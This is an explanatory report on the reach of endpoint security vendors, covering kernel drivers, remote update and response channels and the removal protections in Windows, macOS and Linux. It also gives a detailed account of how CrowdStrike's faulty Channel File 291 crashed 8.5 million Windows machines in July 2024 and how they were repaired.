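# Installed base and kernel-level privileges of the largest endpoint security vendors

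## What endpoint security software is and how to judge its reach

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software to businesses, released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, forced broadcasters off the air and left people without access to healthcare and banking services. Microsoft estimated that the crashed machines were less than one percent of all Windows devices (*Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). Since one supplier can cause that much disruption through so small a share of the world's computers, it is worth knowing how far its reach extends and how an outsider could judge it.

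Endpoint security software protects endpoints, the industry's term for the computers that people and programs work on, such as laptops, servers and the computers that run airport displays. The customer installs a security program, called an endpoint agent, on each one. CrowdStrike's product is Falcon, and the company calls its agent a sensor. Microsoft sells a competing product, Defender for Endpoint, and also makes Windows, the operating system both run on.

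### What an endpoint agent does

An endpoint agent monitors activity on a machine, blocks what looks like an attack, and reports back. It depends on the operating system for some of what it monitors. Windows can notify a security product whenever a program starts or a file is created, changed or deleted, according to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools*, and many vendors also collect network data.

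Deciding whether activity is malicious is harder, because few single events prove anything. Word processors normally open documents, but if one then starts a command prompt and looks for stored passwords, an attacker has probably taken control of it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the company's sensor keeps a filtered record of past events on the machine, and how a detection engine combines that record with live activity to find suspicious patterns. Some of the detection rules come with the program, and others arrive from CrowdStrike's cloud service.

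An endpoint agent has to block a suspicious action before it finishes, so it needs the power to stop a program from starting or a file from being written to disk. It can also block legitimate actions by mistake. *Defensive Technology*, a text/plain blog post by a member of the Microsoft Defender team, describes how a Defender filter briefly stopped Microsoft employees from playing Netflix in the company's browser in 2024. The filter had blocked messages from the component that handles copy-protected video. The software didn't crash and was following its rules, but the rules were wrong for that case.

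The vendor and the customer both control the endpoint agent remotely. The vendor's cloud service collects reports and sends out new detection rules, while the customer's administrators use a console to set policy and act on particular machines. CrowdStrike can deliver both policy changes and new detection rules as small configuration files called channel files. The CrowdStrike glossary for the 2024 incident compares these files to instruction manuals for sensors, updated when an administrator edits a policy or the company revises its detection logic.

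Administrators can use the console to act on devices as well as read alerts. The actions Microsoft lists for a single device include running a scan, restricting which applications may run, isolating the device from the network and opening a live session on it.

All of this requires a standing connection to the vendor. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said antivirus software needs a connection that is "permanent, encrypted, and non-verifiable", in a 2022 statement quoted in ITPro's *Germany advises against using Kaspersky software due to hacking risk*. The customer can see that the software exchanges data with the vendor but cannot readily check what the data contains.

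### Kernel mode and user mode

The damage a fault in endpoint security software does depends on where the faulty code runs. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes the two modes of a Windows processor. Applications run in user mode, where Windows gives each one its own private memory, so one application cannot alter another's data and the others keep running if it crashes. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, along with many drivers, which are components that extend the operating system. All code in kernel mode shares a single memory space, so drivers are not isolated from one another or from Windows itself.

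If a text editor tries to read from a memory address that does not correspond to any memory, Windows closes the editor and the user loses any unsaved work. The same mistake in a kernel-mode driver stops the whole machine and brings up a blue screen. Such mistakes are a common cause of Windows crashes, according to Windows Internals' *Why Does Windows Crash?*, and one of them caused the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024.

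Microsoft's *Blue screen data* explains that Windows halts on purpose after a kernel error because the system's state can no longer be trusted, and continuing could corrupt data or weaken security.

Security vendors put code in the kernel because a kernel driver can see activity across the whole system and load early in the boot process, before malicious software that tries to start first. It can also be faster when there is a lot of data to inspect, and it is harder for an intruder to switch off, even one with administrator rights. The drawback, according to Microsoft, is that kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Microsoft advises keeping only enough code in the kernel to collect data and enforce decisions, and doing the rest in user mode, including reading new content from the vendor.

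Since November 2026, the Windows endpoint security platform, described in Microsoft's *What's next*, has also let a security product watch and block activity from user mode without its own kernel driver for those tasks. This should make crashes less damaging. It does much less to reduce the vendor's authority, because a user-mode product that can stop any program from starting can still stop the wrong one on every machine where it runs.

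### Program updates and content updates

Vendors change an endpoint agent's behaviour remotely in two ways, and the difference between them matters a great deal for speed.

A program update replaces the code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version of the sensor goes through automated testing, then to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. With this staged release, a small group encounters any problem first. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind the latest.

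A content update supplies new detection rules or settings without changing the program's code. CrowdStrike calls the fast-moving kind Rapid Response Content. The program contains templates, each for one type of suspicious behaviour, and a content update delivers filled-in copies that specify what to look for. This lets CrowdStrike respond to a new attack technique without shipping a new program. Before the July 2024 failure, this content did not go through the staged release used for program updates, and a customer who had deliberately stayed two versions behind could still receive a new content file as soon as CrowdStrike released it.

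CrowdStrike stresses that this content is configuration data and "is not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but code already on the machine reads the data and acts on it. If that code cannot handle a bad data file, the file can crash the machine, just as a bad program can.

Outside testing has the same gap. CrowdStrike submits each Windows sensor release to Microsoft's driver certification programme, where the tests use the channel files current at the time. The tests cannot cover channel files that CrowdStrike writes later, even though those files will change how the certified driver behaves.

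### Four questions about privileged reach

Privileged reach means what a vendor could do through its endpoint agents. Four questions bring it into view:

1. How many machines run the vendor's endpoint agent? This number is the installed base.
2. What authority does the endpoint agent have on each machine? Kernel access is part of the answer, and so is the power to block programs, cut off the network or run commands.
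3. How fast can the vendor change the software's behaviour remotely, and can anyone slow it down? In July 2024 CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, which was too late for millions of machines.
4. What depends on those machines? A crashed laptop delays one person's work, while a crashed server in a hospital or an airline can stop the work of thousands.

Software can rank high on one of these questions and low on another, so a single measure such as market share is not enough. The maker of a popular web browser can change code on an enormous number of computers within days, but the browser runs in user mode with limited rights. A graphics card maker has drivers in the kernel, but many owners go months without installing a new one. Endpoint security software is unusual in combining high privileges with very fast remote updates. The 2024 failure also showed why the fourth question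 matters. The outage affected under one percent of Windows machines, and Microsoft attributed its broad effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services.

Reach is what could be done through a vendor's software, whether or not the vendor means any harm. When BSI warned against antivirus products from the Russian company Kaspersky in March 2022, it said the manufacturer could carry out attacks itself or be forced to. It also said an intruder could spy on the manufacturer without its knowledge or use its software to attack its customers. A vendor can also do harm by mistake, as CrowdStrike did. The likelihood of each of these risks varies by vendor, but all of them work through the same installed software.

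### Disabling a machine and directing it

Disabling a machine means stopping it from working. Directing it means making it do something that someone else has chosen, such as running a command, installing a program or sending out files. The two powers require different evidence, because an accident can disable millions of machines, while directing them takes intent and a working channel for instructions.

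When the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products, it made the case that it matters who can direct a security vendor. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the department argued that software with kernel-level access lets the vendor's employees reach everything on a device. Kaspersky did not dispute that Russian law obliges it to cooperate with the country's security services. The department concluded that the Russian government could use the company to install malicious tools on American machines, or to withhold updates from chosen customers and leave them open to attack. Withholding updates is an easily overlooked use of reach because nothing visible happens on the machine.

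Kaspersky answered that it had safeguards against malicious code reaching users, and that its staff in Russia could see only data that did not identify individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the company's leaders could change internal data policies whenever they liked. It added that Kaspersky would not need to plant anything, because telling an attacker which machines run which vulnerable software would be a great help. This argument is about capability and leaves open how probable such abuse was, though it is hard to see what safeguard run by the vendor could have settled the matter.

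A few months later, Kaspersky showed publicly that a vendor can use an update to replace the software on its customers' machines. It was leaving the American market and had arranged to pass its customers to another company. In September 2024 an update removed Kaspersky's antivirus software from nearly a million machines in the United States and installed a different product, UltraAV, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*. Kaspersky said that it wanted to avoid a gap in protection and had told customers about the transition, but several users complained that they had received no notice.

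Business products also include features that let customers control their machines remotely. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Endpoint Security Real Time Response* advertises the ability to run commands or custom scripts on any managed endpoint at any time, and the interface documented in CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin* can send one administrator command to a batch of machines. Microsoft offers a remote shell, a command line on a distant machine, which *Investigate entities on devices using live response* describes as a way to collect evidence and contain threats.

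Even a Falcon administrator does not have remote command access by default, and the customer must assign the role to each person who needs it, according to CrowdStrike's *How to Remotely Remediate an Incident*. This restricts the customer's staff, but it is much weaker evidence of limits on what the vendor, or an intruder inside the vendor's cloud service, could do with the same tools.

What an attacker could do also depends on the route they use. CrowdStrike's fastest channel, rapid content, can tell a sensor to observe, detect or prevent a behaviour. By design, a malicious rapid content update could therefore block legitimate programs but could not run arbitrary code. To do that, an attacker would need a program update, a remote command or a flaw in the sensor.

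### A formula for the number of machines disabled

For the disabling half of the problem, a short formula separates the things that determine the size of a failure:

D = N × e × f

- D is the number of machines that the faulty update disables.
- N is the installed base, the number of machines on which the vendor's endpoint agent is running.
- e is the share of N that receives the faulty update before the vendor withdraws it.
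- f is the share of those recipients that fail.

Both e and f lie between zero and one. The value of e depends on how long the update is distributed, how many machines are online during that time, and how many run an operating system and program version the update applies to. Staged release can lower e, because if machines in the first small group crash and the vendor stops there, most of the installed base never receives the update.

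The value of f depends on the fault. A fault that appears only with a rare combination of settings keeps f small. In July 2024, the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of a certain kind of communication between programs, so a machine that had received the file could fail during normal use. Better error handling lowers f, and so does moving the code that reads content into user mode, because the endpoint agent may then fail while the machine keeps running.

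The formula can also estimate the installed base from an actual failure. If D is known, then N = D / (e × f). Neither share can exceed one, so the installed base must be at least as large as the number of machines disabled. A more precise figure requires estimates of e and f, and all the figures must refer to the same population of machines. The CrowdStrike update affected only Windows, so if N includes Macs and Linux machines, they must be counted in e as machines that did not receive it.

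D leaves out machines that keep running but become useless because a server they rely on has crashed. It also counts a cash register and a hospital server as one machine each, and doesn't measure how long either stays down.

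## Establishing what the software is allowed to do on each machine

A vendor could do more through its endpoint agents than crash machines. How much more depends on the authority the software has on each machine, and on Windows no ordinary program can defend itself against it. A Microsoft customer asked how to stop antivirus software from shutting down an important service on its servers. Raymond Chen (2026) replied in *How can I make sure the anti-malware software doesn't terminate my custom service?* that this is impossible, because malware would use the same defence. Even if security software could not close the service, it could keep it from getting any processor time. The customer can ask each security vendor to exempt its service, but then malware might pose as that service to escape detection.

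Several components share this authority, and they start at different times. Reed's *Driving lessons*, an unusually full account published by the British security company Sophos, describes the five kernel drivers in the 2024 version of the company's Intercept X product. Microsoft found four CrowdStrike driver modules in crash reports from July 2024. Vendors divide the work differently, but the main steps are similar.

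### Before any program runs

A Windows machine loads some drivers before almost anything else, including the ones it needs to read its disk. Malware that loads among them can hide from security software that starts later. Windows therefore lets security vendors supply an early launch antimalware (ELAM) driver, which starts before other companies' components. According to Microsoft's *ELAM Driver Requirements*, this driver classifies each of those components as known good, known bad or unknown. Windows then decides which to load, and by default it refuses the known bad ones. Administrators can change that policy. Microsoft updates Defender's ELAM driver every month.

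Sophos's early-launch driver does little beyond blocking drivers on a list of malicious ones, which is its only input. Sophos's user-mode software adds each new malicious driver it detects to the list, and the block takes effect the next time the machine starts. Drivers signed by Microsoft or Sophos are exempt.

The main Sophos driver starts during the same phase, before Windows has made the system drive available. It cannot read a settings file yet, so it takes its settings from the registry, the Windows configuration database. CrowdStrike also has a small early-launch driver and a larger main one, and separate drivers for checking firmware and controlling attached devices.

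Errors in drivers that load this early are hard to repair because the machine may crash every time it starts. Someone may then have to start each machine in recovery mode to fix the error.

### One suspicious program, from launch to block

Suppose an employee downloads ransomware disguised as an invoice. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The endpoint agent has several chances to stop the program.

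The software can scan the file as soon as the browser saves it to disk, because a driver called a file filter sits between programs and the file system and is notified of each new file. In this case the ransomware is new, so the scan finds nothing.

When the employee opens the file, Windows creates a process, which holds the running program, and a first thread, the sequence of instructions the processor will carry out. Before that thread runs, Windows calls the drivers that have registered for notice of new processes. Microsoft's *CreateProcessNotifyEx routine* explains that a driver can make the launch fail by changing a status value to an error code.

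To help with that decision, Windows gives the driver the program's file name and the command that launched it, according to Microsoft's *PS_CREATE_NOTIFY_INFO structure (ntddk.h)*. The command is useful because attackers often misuse legitimate programs that come with Windows, and then only the instructions after the file name reveal the attack. Windows can also notify drivers when a thread starts, which helps catch malware that runs its code inside another program.

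Sophos's main driver can pass an event to the company's user-mode software and wait for a decision. The software can set how long the driver waits, or have it report the event and continue without waiting. Waiting gives the software time to stop a program before it does any harm, but it delays every launch that the software checks. Microsoft's Defender is similarly split between a kernel driver that gathers events and a user-mode scanning service.

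Suppose the software lets the ransomware start, and the ransomware opens the employee's documents and tries to replace each one with an encrypted copy. Every read and write passes through a stack of file filters on its way to the disk. Microsoft gives each filter a number, called its altitude, that fixes its place in the stack. Microsoft's *Load order groups and altitudes for minifilter drivers* lists altitudes from 320000 to 329999 for antivirus filters and from 140000 to 149999 for encryption filters. The higher filter receives a write first, so antivirus software can inspect a file before a legitimate encryption product encrypts it.

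Windows can call a file filter before an operation reaches the file system and again after it completes. On the earlier call, the filter can let the operation through or hold it while another part of the product examines it. If the filter holds the operation, it must later resume or complete it, according to Microsoft's *Processing I/O Operations*. The filter can also complete the operation itself, in which case the request goes no further down the stack, according to OSR, a company that specialises in Windows drivers. A filter can therefore refuse a write by returning an error, which leaves the file unchanged.

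Sophos has a separate driver that detects and blocks bulk encryption. A single encrypted file is weak evidence of an attack, since people encrypt files for good reasons.

Ransomware may also contact its operator over the internet, and a network filter can intercept that connection. Sophos's network driver passes traffic to user-mode programs for inspection. The software can block the traffic, and the user-mode programs can also alter it, for example by replacing a malicious website with a warning page.

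By this stage the endpoint agent has good reason to shut down the ransomware. A faulty rule can make the agent use the same powers against a legitimate program, as Microsoft's employees found with Netflix.

### Protection against removal

Intruders who gain administrator rights often try to switch off the security software, so vendors protect it even from administrators. Sophos's main driver protects the product's files, settings and services. The customer can turn this protection on or off and set a password for it, but Sophos supplies the list of what to protect and signs it digitally, and the driver checks the signature.

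Since Windows 8.1, a vendor with an early-launch driver has been able to run its user-mode software as a protected service. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* explains that Windows loads only its own code and code signed by the vendor into such a service. Other programs cannot insert code into it, and even administrators cannot stop it. The service must mark itself as unprotected before an uninstaller can remove it.

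This makes sense against intruders, but it also limits the machine's owner. A customer who no longer trusts the vendor has to rely on the vendor's software to allow its own removal, or find a way to start the machine without it.

The protection is also incomplete. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* (2026) covered research showing that someone who already has administrator rights could misuse a Defender driver.

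### Why vendors work in the kernel

At a Microsoft summit for security vendors, Alex Ionescu, the original architect of CrowdStrike's kernel software, gave four reasons for running security software in the kernel. *Bob and Alice in Kernel-land*, by the security researcher Matt Suiche, summarises them as visibility, enforcement, protection from tampering, and performance. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* adds the need to load early. Microsoft's July 2024 assessment gives much the same reasons. Neither company was neutral, since CrowdStrike's kernel driver had just crashed millions of machines and Microsoft sells a competing product with kernel drivers.

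For visibility from user mode, Microsoft pointed to Event Tracing for Windows, which streams records of system activity, and the Antimalware Scan Interface, which gives security products access to content such as scripts. CrowdStrike already uses both. It objected that an intruder with administrator rights could tamper with event tracing, although Microsoft had introduced a more resistant version in Windows 10. Event records also cannot prevent damage, because a record of a file being overwritten arrives too late to save the file. In 2024 vendors still needed a driver to block such actions reliably, though the Windows endpoint security platform has since reduced that need.

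The need to load early is the hardest argument for kernel access to dispute, because user-mode programs have not started at that point. Microsoft accepts this argument, but it justifies only some kernel code, and Sophos's early-launch driver shows how small that code can be. CrowdStrike wants a larger presence from the start so that it can check the rest of the start-up process. If malware has already altered the components a security product relies on, the product may be working from false information.

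Microsoft was more doubtful about the speed benefits of running in the kernel. It called them potential benefits, gave heavy network traffic as an example, and said that software could do much of the collection and analysis efficiently outside the kernel. CrowdStrike replied that ransomware can be written so that its changes reach the disk only as paging, the process by which Windows moves data between memory and disk. If Windows had to wait for a user-mode program to approve that operation, the program's own memory might also be waiting on the disk. This is a good argument for keeping that check in the kernel, but not for keeping the many checks that can tolerate a delay there.

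To guard against tampering, Microsoft recommended protected services and enclaves (areas of memory that Windows isolates with the processor's virtualisation features). CrowdStrike had adopted protected services early, but still wanted a kernel driver that would keep working if an attacker stopped the user-mode service, and would try to restart it.

CrowdStrike also said it kept some code in the kernel because older versions of Windows needed it there. It still supported customers on Windows 7 and, for simplicity, shipped a single kernel-level sensor for all versions of Windows, so this code stayed in the kernel even on newer versions that could run it in user mode.

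Microsoft weighed these arguments against the risk of crashes, which had led it to move some of its own code out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files. CrowdStrike replied that user mode does not guarantee reliability, because some bugs in user-mode security services can also crash the machine. That is true, but fewer kinds of bugs can do so from user mode than from the kernel. Together, the arguments fit Microsoft's advice to keep only a small driver in the kernel, and they make a weak case for interpreting complicated rule files there.

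Windows places some limits on kernel drivers. Before Windows Vista, security vendors often rewrote parts of the kernel to get the access they wanted. Microsoft has since provided official interfaces, required drivers to carry digital signatures, and added PatchGuard, which protects the kernel from modification. CrowdStrike's sensor also disables some of its own functions when it runs on a kernel version that the company has not fully tested. These measures make drivers more stable and harder to forge, but vendors can still block programs.

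### How many vendors have file filters

Hundreds of companies have this kind of access. Suiche (2024) counted at least 1,152 endpoint security drivers from 637 vendors in Microsoft's public register of file-filter altitudes. The count combines two of Microsoft's groups, Activity Monitor and Anti-Virus. The whole register held 2,069 drivers.

The figures are approximate. Suiche's table lists 772 drivers in one group and 379 in the other, a total of 1,151. It lists 475 companies in the first group and 202 in the second, which add up to 677. The lower figure of 637 presumably includes each company with drivers in both groups only once.

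Some of these may not be security products. Microsoft defines the Activity Monitor group as filters that observe and report on file activity, which a product could do for other reasons. But leaving the group out would exclude CrowdStrike's main driver. The register also omits products that work only on network traffic, and it may miss some file filters, since a company with an assigned altitude can create more altitudes without a new request. Suiche had no equivalent data for macOS or Linux.

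The register lists drivers but not the machines they run on, so a product with fifty customers counts the same as CrowdStrike's. It is good evidence that hundreds of companies have sought to place drivers in the Windows file system, but it cannot show which of them could cause widespread harm.

### Authority that does not depend on the kernel

Much of what people can do through an endpoint agent, such as running remote commands or isolating a machine, needs no kernel driver. These functions matter most for directing a machine because they let someone choose a new action immediately instead of waiting for a rule to match.

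CrowdStrike's customers control remote response through policies that they attach to groups of machines. CrowdStrike provides separate switches for running any program on a machine, sending files to it, extracting files from it and running custom scripts. Another switch allows staff to copy the memory of a running process on Windows, and that memory may contain passwords or other confidential data.

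Staff also need one of three responder roles. The lowest lets them view files and processes, while higher ones let them delete files or run programs. According to CrowdStrike's instructions, remote response works on a Windows machine only if the machine belongs to a group whose policy enables it. The instructions list no policy requirement for Macs.

Microsoft has similar controls for Defender. Staff can run basic or advanced commands depending on their role, and the console shows who opened each session and logs the commands. Unsigned scripts require a separate setting, and Microsoft's *Initiate live response session* advises against using them. CrowdStrike also records who used remote response, when, and on which machine, and its *Real Time Response* describes how AI tools can search that record. These logs help establish what happened, but a command has usually taken effect by the time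 anyone reads them.

CrowdStrike also promotes tools that can repair files across thousands of endpoints, push scripts or settings to chosen groups, and isolate a machine as soon as a serious alert appears. Isolation is a routine defense, but isolating the wrong server can be as disruptive as a crash, because everyone who depends on the server loses access even though it keeps running. Defender can limit the disruption by blocking only suspicious network addresses, which Microsoft says allows a server to keep operating.

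CrowdStrike's detection engineers write new rules and send them out without needing a responder role at the customer's company. Some customers also pay the vendor to handle attacks for them, through services such as CrowdStrike's Falcon Complete, and the vendor's analysts can then act on those customers' machines.

Sophos can also change its software through feature flags, which are remote switches for functions already in the program. In 2024 it used one to introduce protection against bulk encryption on removable drives. The new program reached customers between 21 May and 6 June with the function switched off. Sophos then turned it on in stages between 10 and 26 June, without another program update. Customers can prevent such changes by choosing a fixed version, which freezes both the program and its flags.

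| Change or action | Who can start it | What restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| New program code, including drivers | The vendor | The customer can stay on an older version |
| New detection rules | The vendor's engineers | The customer can exempt some files and programs; CrowdStrike's customers gained control over timing after July 2024 |
| Feature flags at Sophos | The vendor | The customer can choose a fixed version |
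| Security policy | The customer's administrators | Permissions in the console |
| Remote commands and file deletion | The customer's staff, or the vendor's if the customer hires them | Responder roles and, for CrowdStrike on Windows, a policy for that group of machines |
| Containment | The customer's staff or an automatic response | Permissions and response settings |

The customer's strongest controls apply to its own employees. Its control over the vendor is mostly limited to delaying changes or making exceptions to them, and only where the vendor has provided a way to do so.

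### macOS and Linux

Apple gives security products much of this authority without letting them load a driver. Its Endpoint Security Framework can notify a user-mode security product of an event, such as a program starting or a file opening, or hold the event until the product allows or denies it. Apple supplies the part that runs in the kernel, so a bug in the vendor's code will normally crash only the vendor's program.

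CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a move on Linux from third-party kernel drivers towards eBPF, which lets vendors run small programs inside the kernel without changing its source code or loading a conventional driver. Linux checks each program before running it and rejects any that could, for example, read memory outside permitted bounds. This prevents many of the errors that crash a machine, but CIRCL cautions that kernel crashes can happen on any operating system.

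CrowdStrike uses both systems and has described them as examples of the user-mode approach it would like to see on Windows. That description is loose for eBPF, because its programs run in the kernel, although Linux restricts them. Microsoft has also rebuilt Defender for Linux around eBPF and reports that the product uses less than one percent of processor time in 95 percent of deployments. This result weakens the general argument that good performance requires a full kernel driver, but it doesn't settle CrowdStrike's point about paging on Windows.

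The Linux approach still has gaps. Suiche, summarizing Ionescu's remarks, notes that eBPF offers only some kernel functions. Linux security modules are more powerful and can enforce decisions throughout the system, but they are meant to be built into the kernel, so a security vendor cannot easily add one to a customer's existing machines. The many variants of Linux make compatibility harder still.

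Remote response differs much less between operating systems. Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint now supports live response capabilities on macOS and Linux* reported that analysts could collect files from these machines and upload and run any Bash script on them. Someone with the right role can therefore run commands on a Mac whose endpoint agent has no kernel driver.

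## How one faulty file disabled 8.5 million machines in July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out two new detection rules, and one of them disabled 8.5 million machines by triggering a programming error that had been in the company's sensor since February. The update contained no new program or remote command. Microsoft examined crash reports from affected machines and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read memory outside the proper area. The main dates come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

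| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | CrowdStrike releases sensor version 7.11, which contains the error |
| 5 March | It stress-tests the new detection template and releases the first rule for it |
| 8–24 April | It releases three more rules |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | It releases two more rules, and Windows machines start to crash |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | It replaces the faulty file |
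| 22 July | It introduces automated repair |
| 24 July | The number of Windows sensors online passes 97% of its earlier level |
| 29 July | The number reaches about 99% |

### A list that was one item too short

The July rules looked for suspicious use of named pipes, a Windows feature that lets programs exchange data. Both ordinary software and intruders use them. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the update targeted malicious pipes that the company had recently seen in common command-and-control frameworks, the toolkits intruders use to direct machines they have broken into.

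When a program creates a named pipe, Windows notifies CrowdStrike's driver. The driver puts details of the event into a list, and a component called the content interpreter compares the list with the current rules. The rules for named pipes arrive in a file called Channel File 291.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, a definitions file gave the template 21 fields, but the code that filled those fields supplied only 20 values.

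A simplified example shows why this did no harm for almost five months. The contents of fields 1 to 20 are invented, but field 21 works as it did in the real rules.

| Field | Value in the list | Rule from March | Rule from July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name of the pipe | Must match a pattern | Must match a pattern |
| 2–20 | Other details of the event | Anything | Anything |
| 21 | None | Anything | Must match a pattern |

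The March rule had a wildcard in field 21, which accepts any value, so the interpreter could apply the rule without reading that field. The July rule required a particular pattern there, so the interpreter tried to read the 21st item from a list of 20.

A computer stores this kind of list as a row of equal slots and finds the 21st by counting from the start. It will count past the end unless the programmer has added a check, and this code had none. Each slot held the eight-byte memory address of one value. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, the 20 addresses filled 160 bytes, and the next eight bytes belonged to the description of the first value. The interpreter treated those eight bytes as another address and tried to read from it. The address did not point to valid memory, so Windows halted the machine.

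Two precautions in the code did not prevent the crash. The interpreter checked whether the address was empty, but the address contained leftover data and passed the check. CrowdStrike had also designed the interpreter to recover from errors in bad content, but according to the error message in the crash record, Windows does not let a driver recover that way from an invalid read of system memory.

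The mistake was in the program that customers had been running since February, but CrowdStrike has given looser accounts elsewhere that make the July rule sound like the mistake. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes a mismatch between a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, compared it to moving a chess piece to a square that does not exist, in a hearing published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). The rule was valid by CrowdStrike's own definitions, and the engineers wrote it in an interface built from the same definitions file, which listed field 21 as available.

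### Why testing missed the error

CrowdStrike could have caught the mismatch when it built the sensor, but its build tools did not compare the number of fields in the definitions file with the number of values in the code. On the day of the failure, the company wrote a patch to add this check, and the patched tool found no other template with the same mistake.

Before releasing version 7.11, CrowdStrike also ran 12 automated test cases across the Windows versions it supported, to check that the new template collected the right data and raised the right alerts. Staff had chosen the contents of the test file by hand, and every rule in it had a wildcard in field 21, so the tests could not have exposed the error.

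The stress test on 5 March was meant to find other problems, such as a template that slowed machines down or produced too many alerts. CrowdStrike tested with a rule that would match any value. That is a sensible way to put a template under load, but it did not require the interpreter to read field 21.

The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April worked as intended on customers' machines. CrowdStrike later listed this record, the stress test and the checks in its content validator among its reasons for trusting the July rules. But the earlier rules had not used field 21 either, so their success was no evidence that a rule could use it safely.

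The content validator, the program that checks new rules before release, passed the July rules because it compared them with the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator. The underlying weakness was that the validator used the same incorrect file as the people writing the rules, so it could not catch a mistake in that file.

CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the real content interpreter before releasing it. That would have been a much better test, since a single Windows machine loaded with the July file would very probably have crashed. Meyers told Congress that the company had used its validators for more than a decade and that the July rules had "tested as clean or good".

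Microsoft certified the driver months before CrowdStrike wrote the July file, so the certification could not cover that file. The missing length check, however, was in the certified driver itself. The certification tests include automated code analysis and fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, but they did not expose the flaw. They could not have included CrowdStrike's first rule for this template, which the company released six days after version 7.11.

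The simplest protection would have been for the interpreter to check that the list had a 21st item before trying to read it. CrowdStrike added this check on 25 July. With it in place, the machines would have kept running despite all the earlier mistakes.

### Why every customer received the file at once

A staged release could have confined the crashes to a small group of machines, though it would not have prevented the error. CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, but Meyers testified that it sent content updates "to all customers in one session", 10 to 12 times a day, because it did not treat them as code.

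CrowdStrike defends fast updates on the grounds that attackers change their methods quickly and customers without the latest rules are exposed in the meantime. That is a good reason to have a fast channel, but it only weakly supports sending every update through it with no test group. CrowdStrike described the July update as a routine one meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Delaying it for most customers by an hour or two would probably have done little harm.

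The industry also knew of the danger. At the same hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had caused blue screens with a faulty update in 2007. He said Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, moving code out of the kernel and building a way to restore machines to a working state automatically. He asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when designing its own process.

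The committee also asked about a news report in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. The company denied that poor quality control had caused the failure and pointed to its testing and validation. This defence is weak because CrowdStrike's own root cause analysis lists a gap in each of those tests. Meyers said that staff had followed the existing process, which would mean the fault lay in the process rather than with one careless employee. Nothing in the analysis contradicts him.

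The committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, and Meyers said it had not. Green also asked in writing how much the company relied on AI or automation to update its products. CrowdStrike answered only that AI had not caused the July failure.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike replaced the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's first statement dates the release to 18 July, which was still the local date at its headquarters on the American west coast.

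The file could crash only Windows machines that ran version 7.11 or later of the sensor and were online to download it during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines do not use Channel File 291. Windows machines that were switched off or offline until after 05:27 received the corrected file instead.

The hour of release affected which computers were hit. The file went out just after midnight in New York, when many office computers would have been off, and in the early afternoon in Sydney, when most would have been on. Servers and airport displays often run around the clock, so the late hour did not protect them.

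Government customers received the same file as other customers. Meyers confirmed that the update went to any suitable Windows machine with a CrowdStrike sensor, whoever owned it. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, said the failure had affected several US federal agencies, including CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

### Why the machines could not fetch the correction

Replacing the file stopped more machines from crashing but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the faulty file to disk, and its driver loads early each time Windows starts. When the next notification about a named pipe arrived, the interpreter read the same rule and crashed the machine again, so many machines restarted over and over.

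A machine could recover if it stayed up long enough to connect to CrowdStrike and download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug machines into a wired network before restarting them, because a wired connection comes up much faster than Wi-Fi. Microsoft's *KB5042421* mentions reports from customers who had succeeded after several restarts. The remaining machines could not receive the repair through the update channel that had delivered the faulty file in minutes, so someone had to go to each one.

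The manual repair was simple for a technician but awkward for anyone else. Whoever did it had to force the machine off, start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and open a command window. They then deleted every file whose name began with C-00000291 from the folder where CrowdStrike keeps its channel files, and restarted the machine. Organisations with thousands of crashed machines had to repeat this on each one, sometimes in places with no technical staff. Meyers said he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

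Disk encryption slowed the work. Many companies use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles a disk's contents so that a thief cannot read them. When someone starts a machine in an unusual way, BitLocker may ask for a recovery key, a long number that is different for each machine. Microsoft told employees to look up the key on a phone by signing in to their work account.

Some organisations could not retrieve their keys so easily. The CyberWire's *Understanding the CrowdStrike-induced Microsoft outage* warned that the keys might be on systems that had also crashed. In that case, an administrator had to restore the server with the keys before repairing the laptops that needed them.

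Microsoft also released a tool that ran most of the repair from a USB drive. Microsoft's *KB5042429* (2024) describes two ways to use it. The first started the machine from the drive and deleted the faulty file automatically, which needed no administrator password but might need the recovery key. The second started the machine in safe mode, which was less likely to need the key but required an administrator account on that machine. If security rules blocked USB drives, a company could start its machines over the local network instead, provided it had a suitable server on the same part of the network.

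Cloud servers needed another method, because customers could not plug a USB drive into them. Administrators could detach the crashed server's virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. If they had a backup of the whole server from before 04:09 UTC, they could restore that instead, though this would presumably lose any data saved since the backup.

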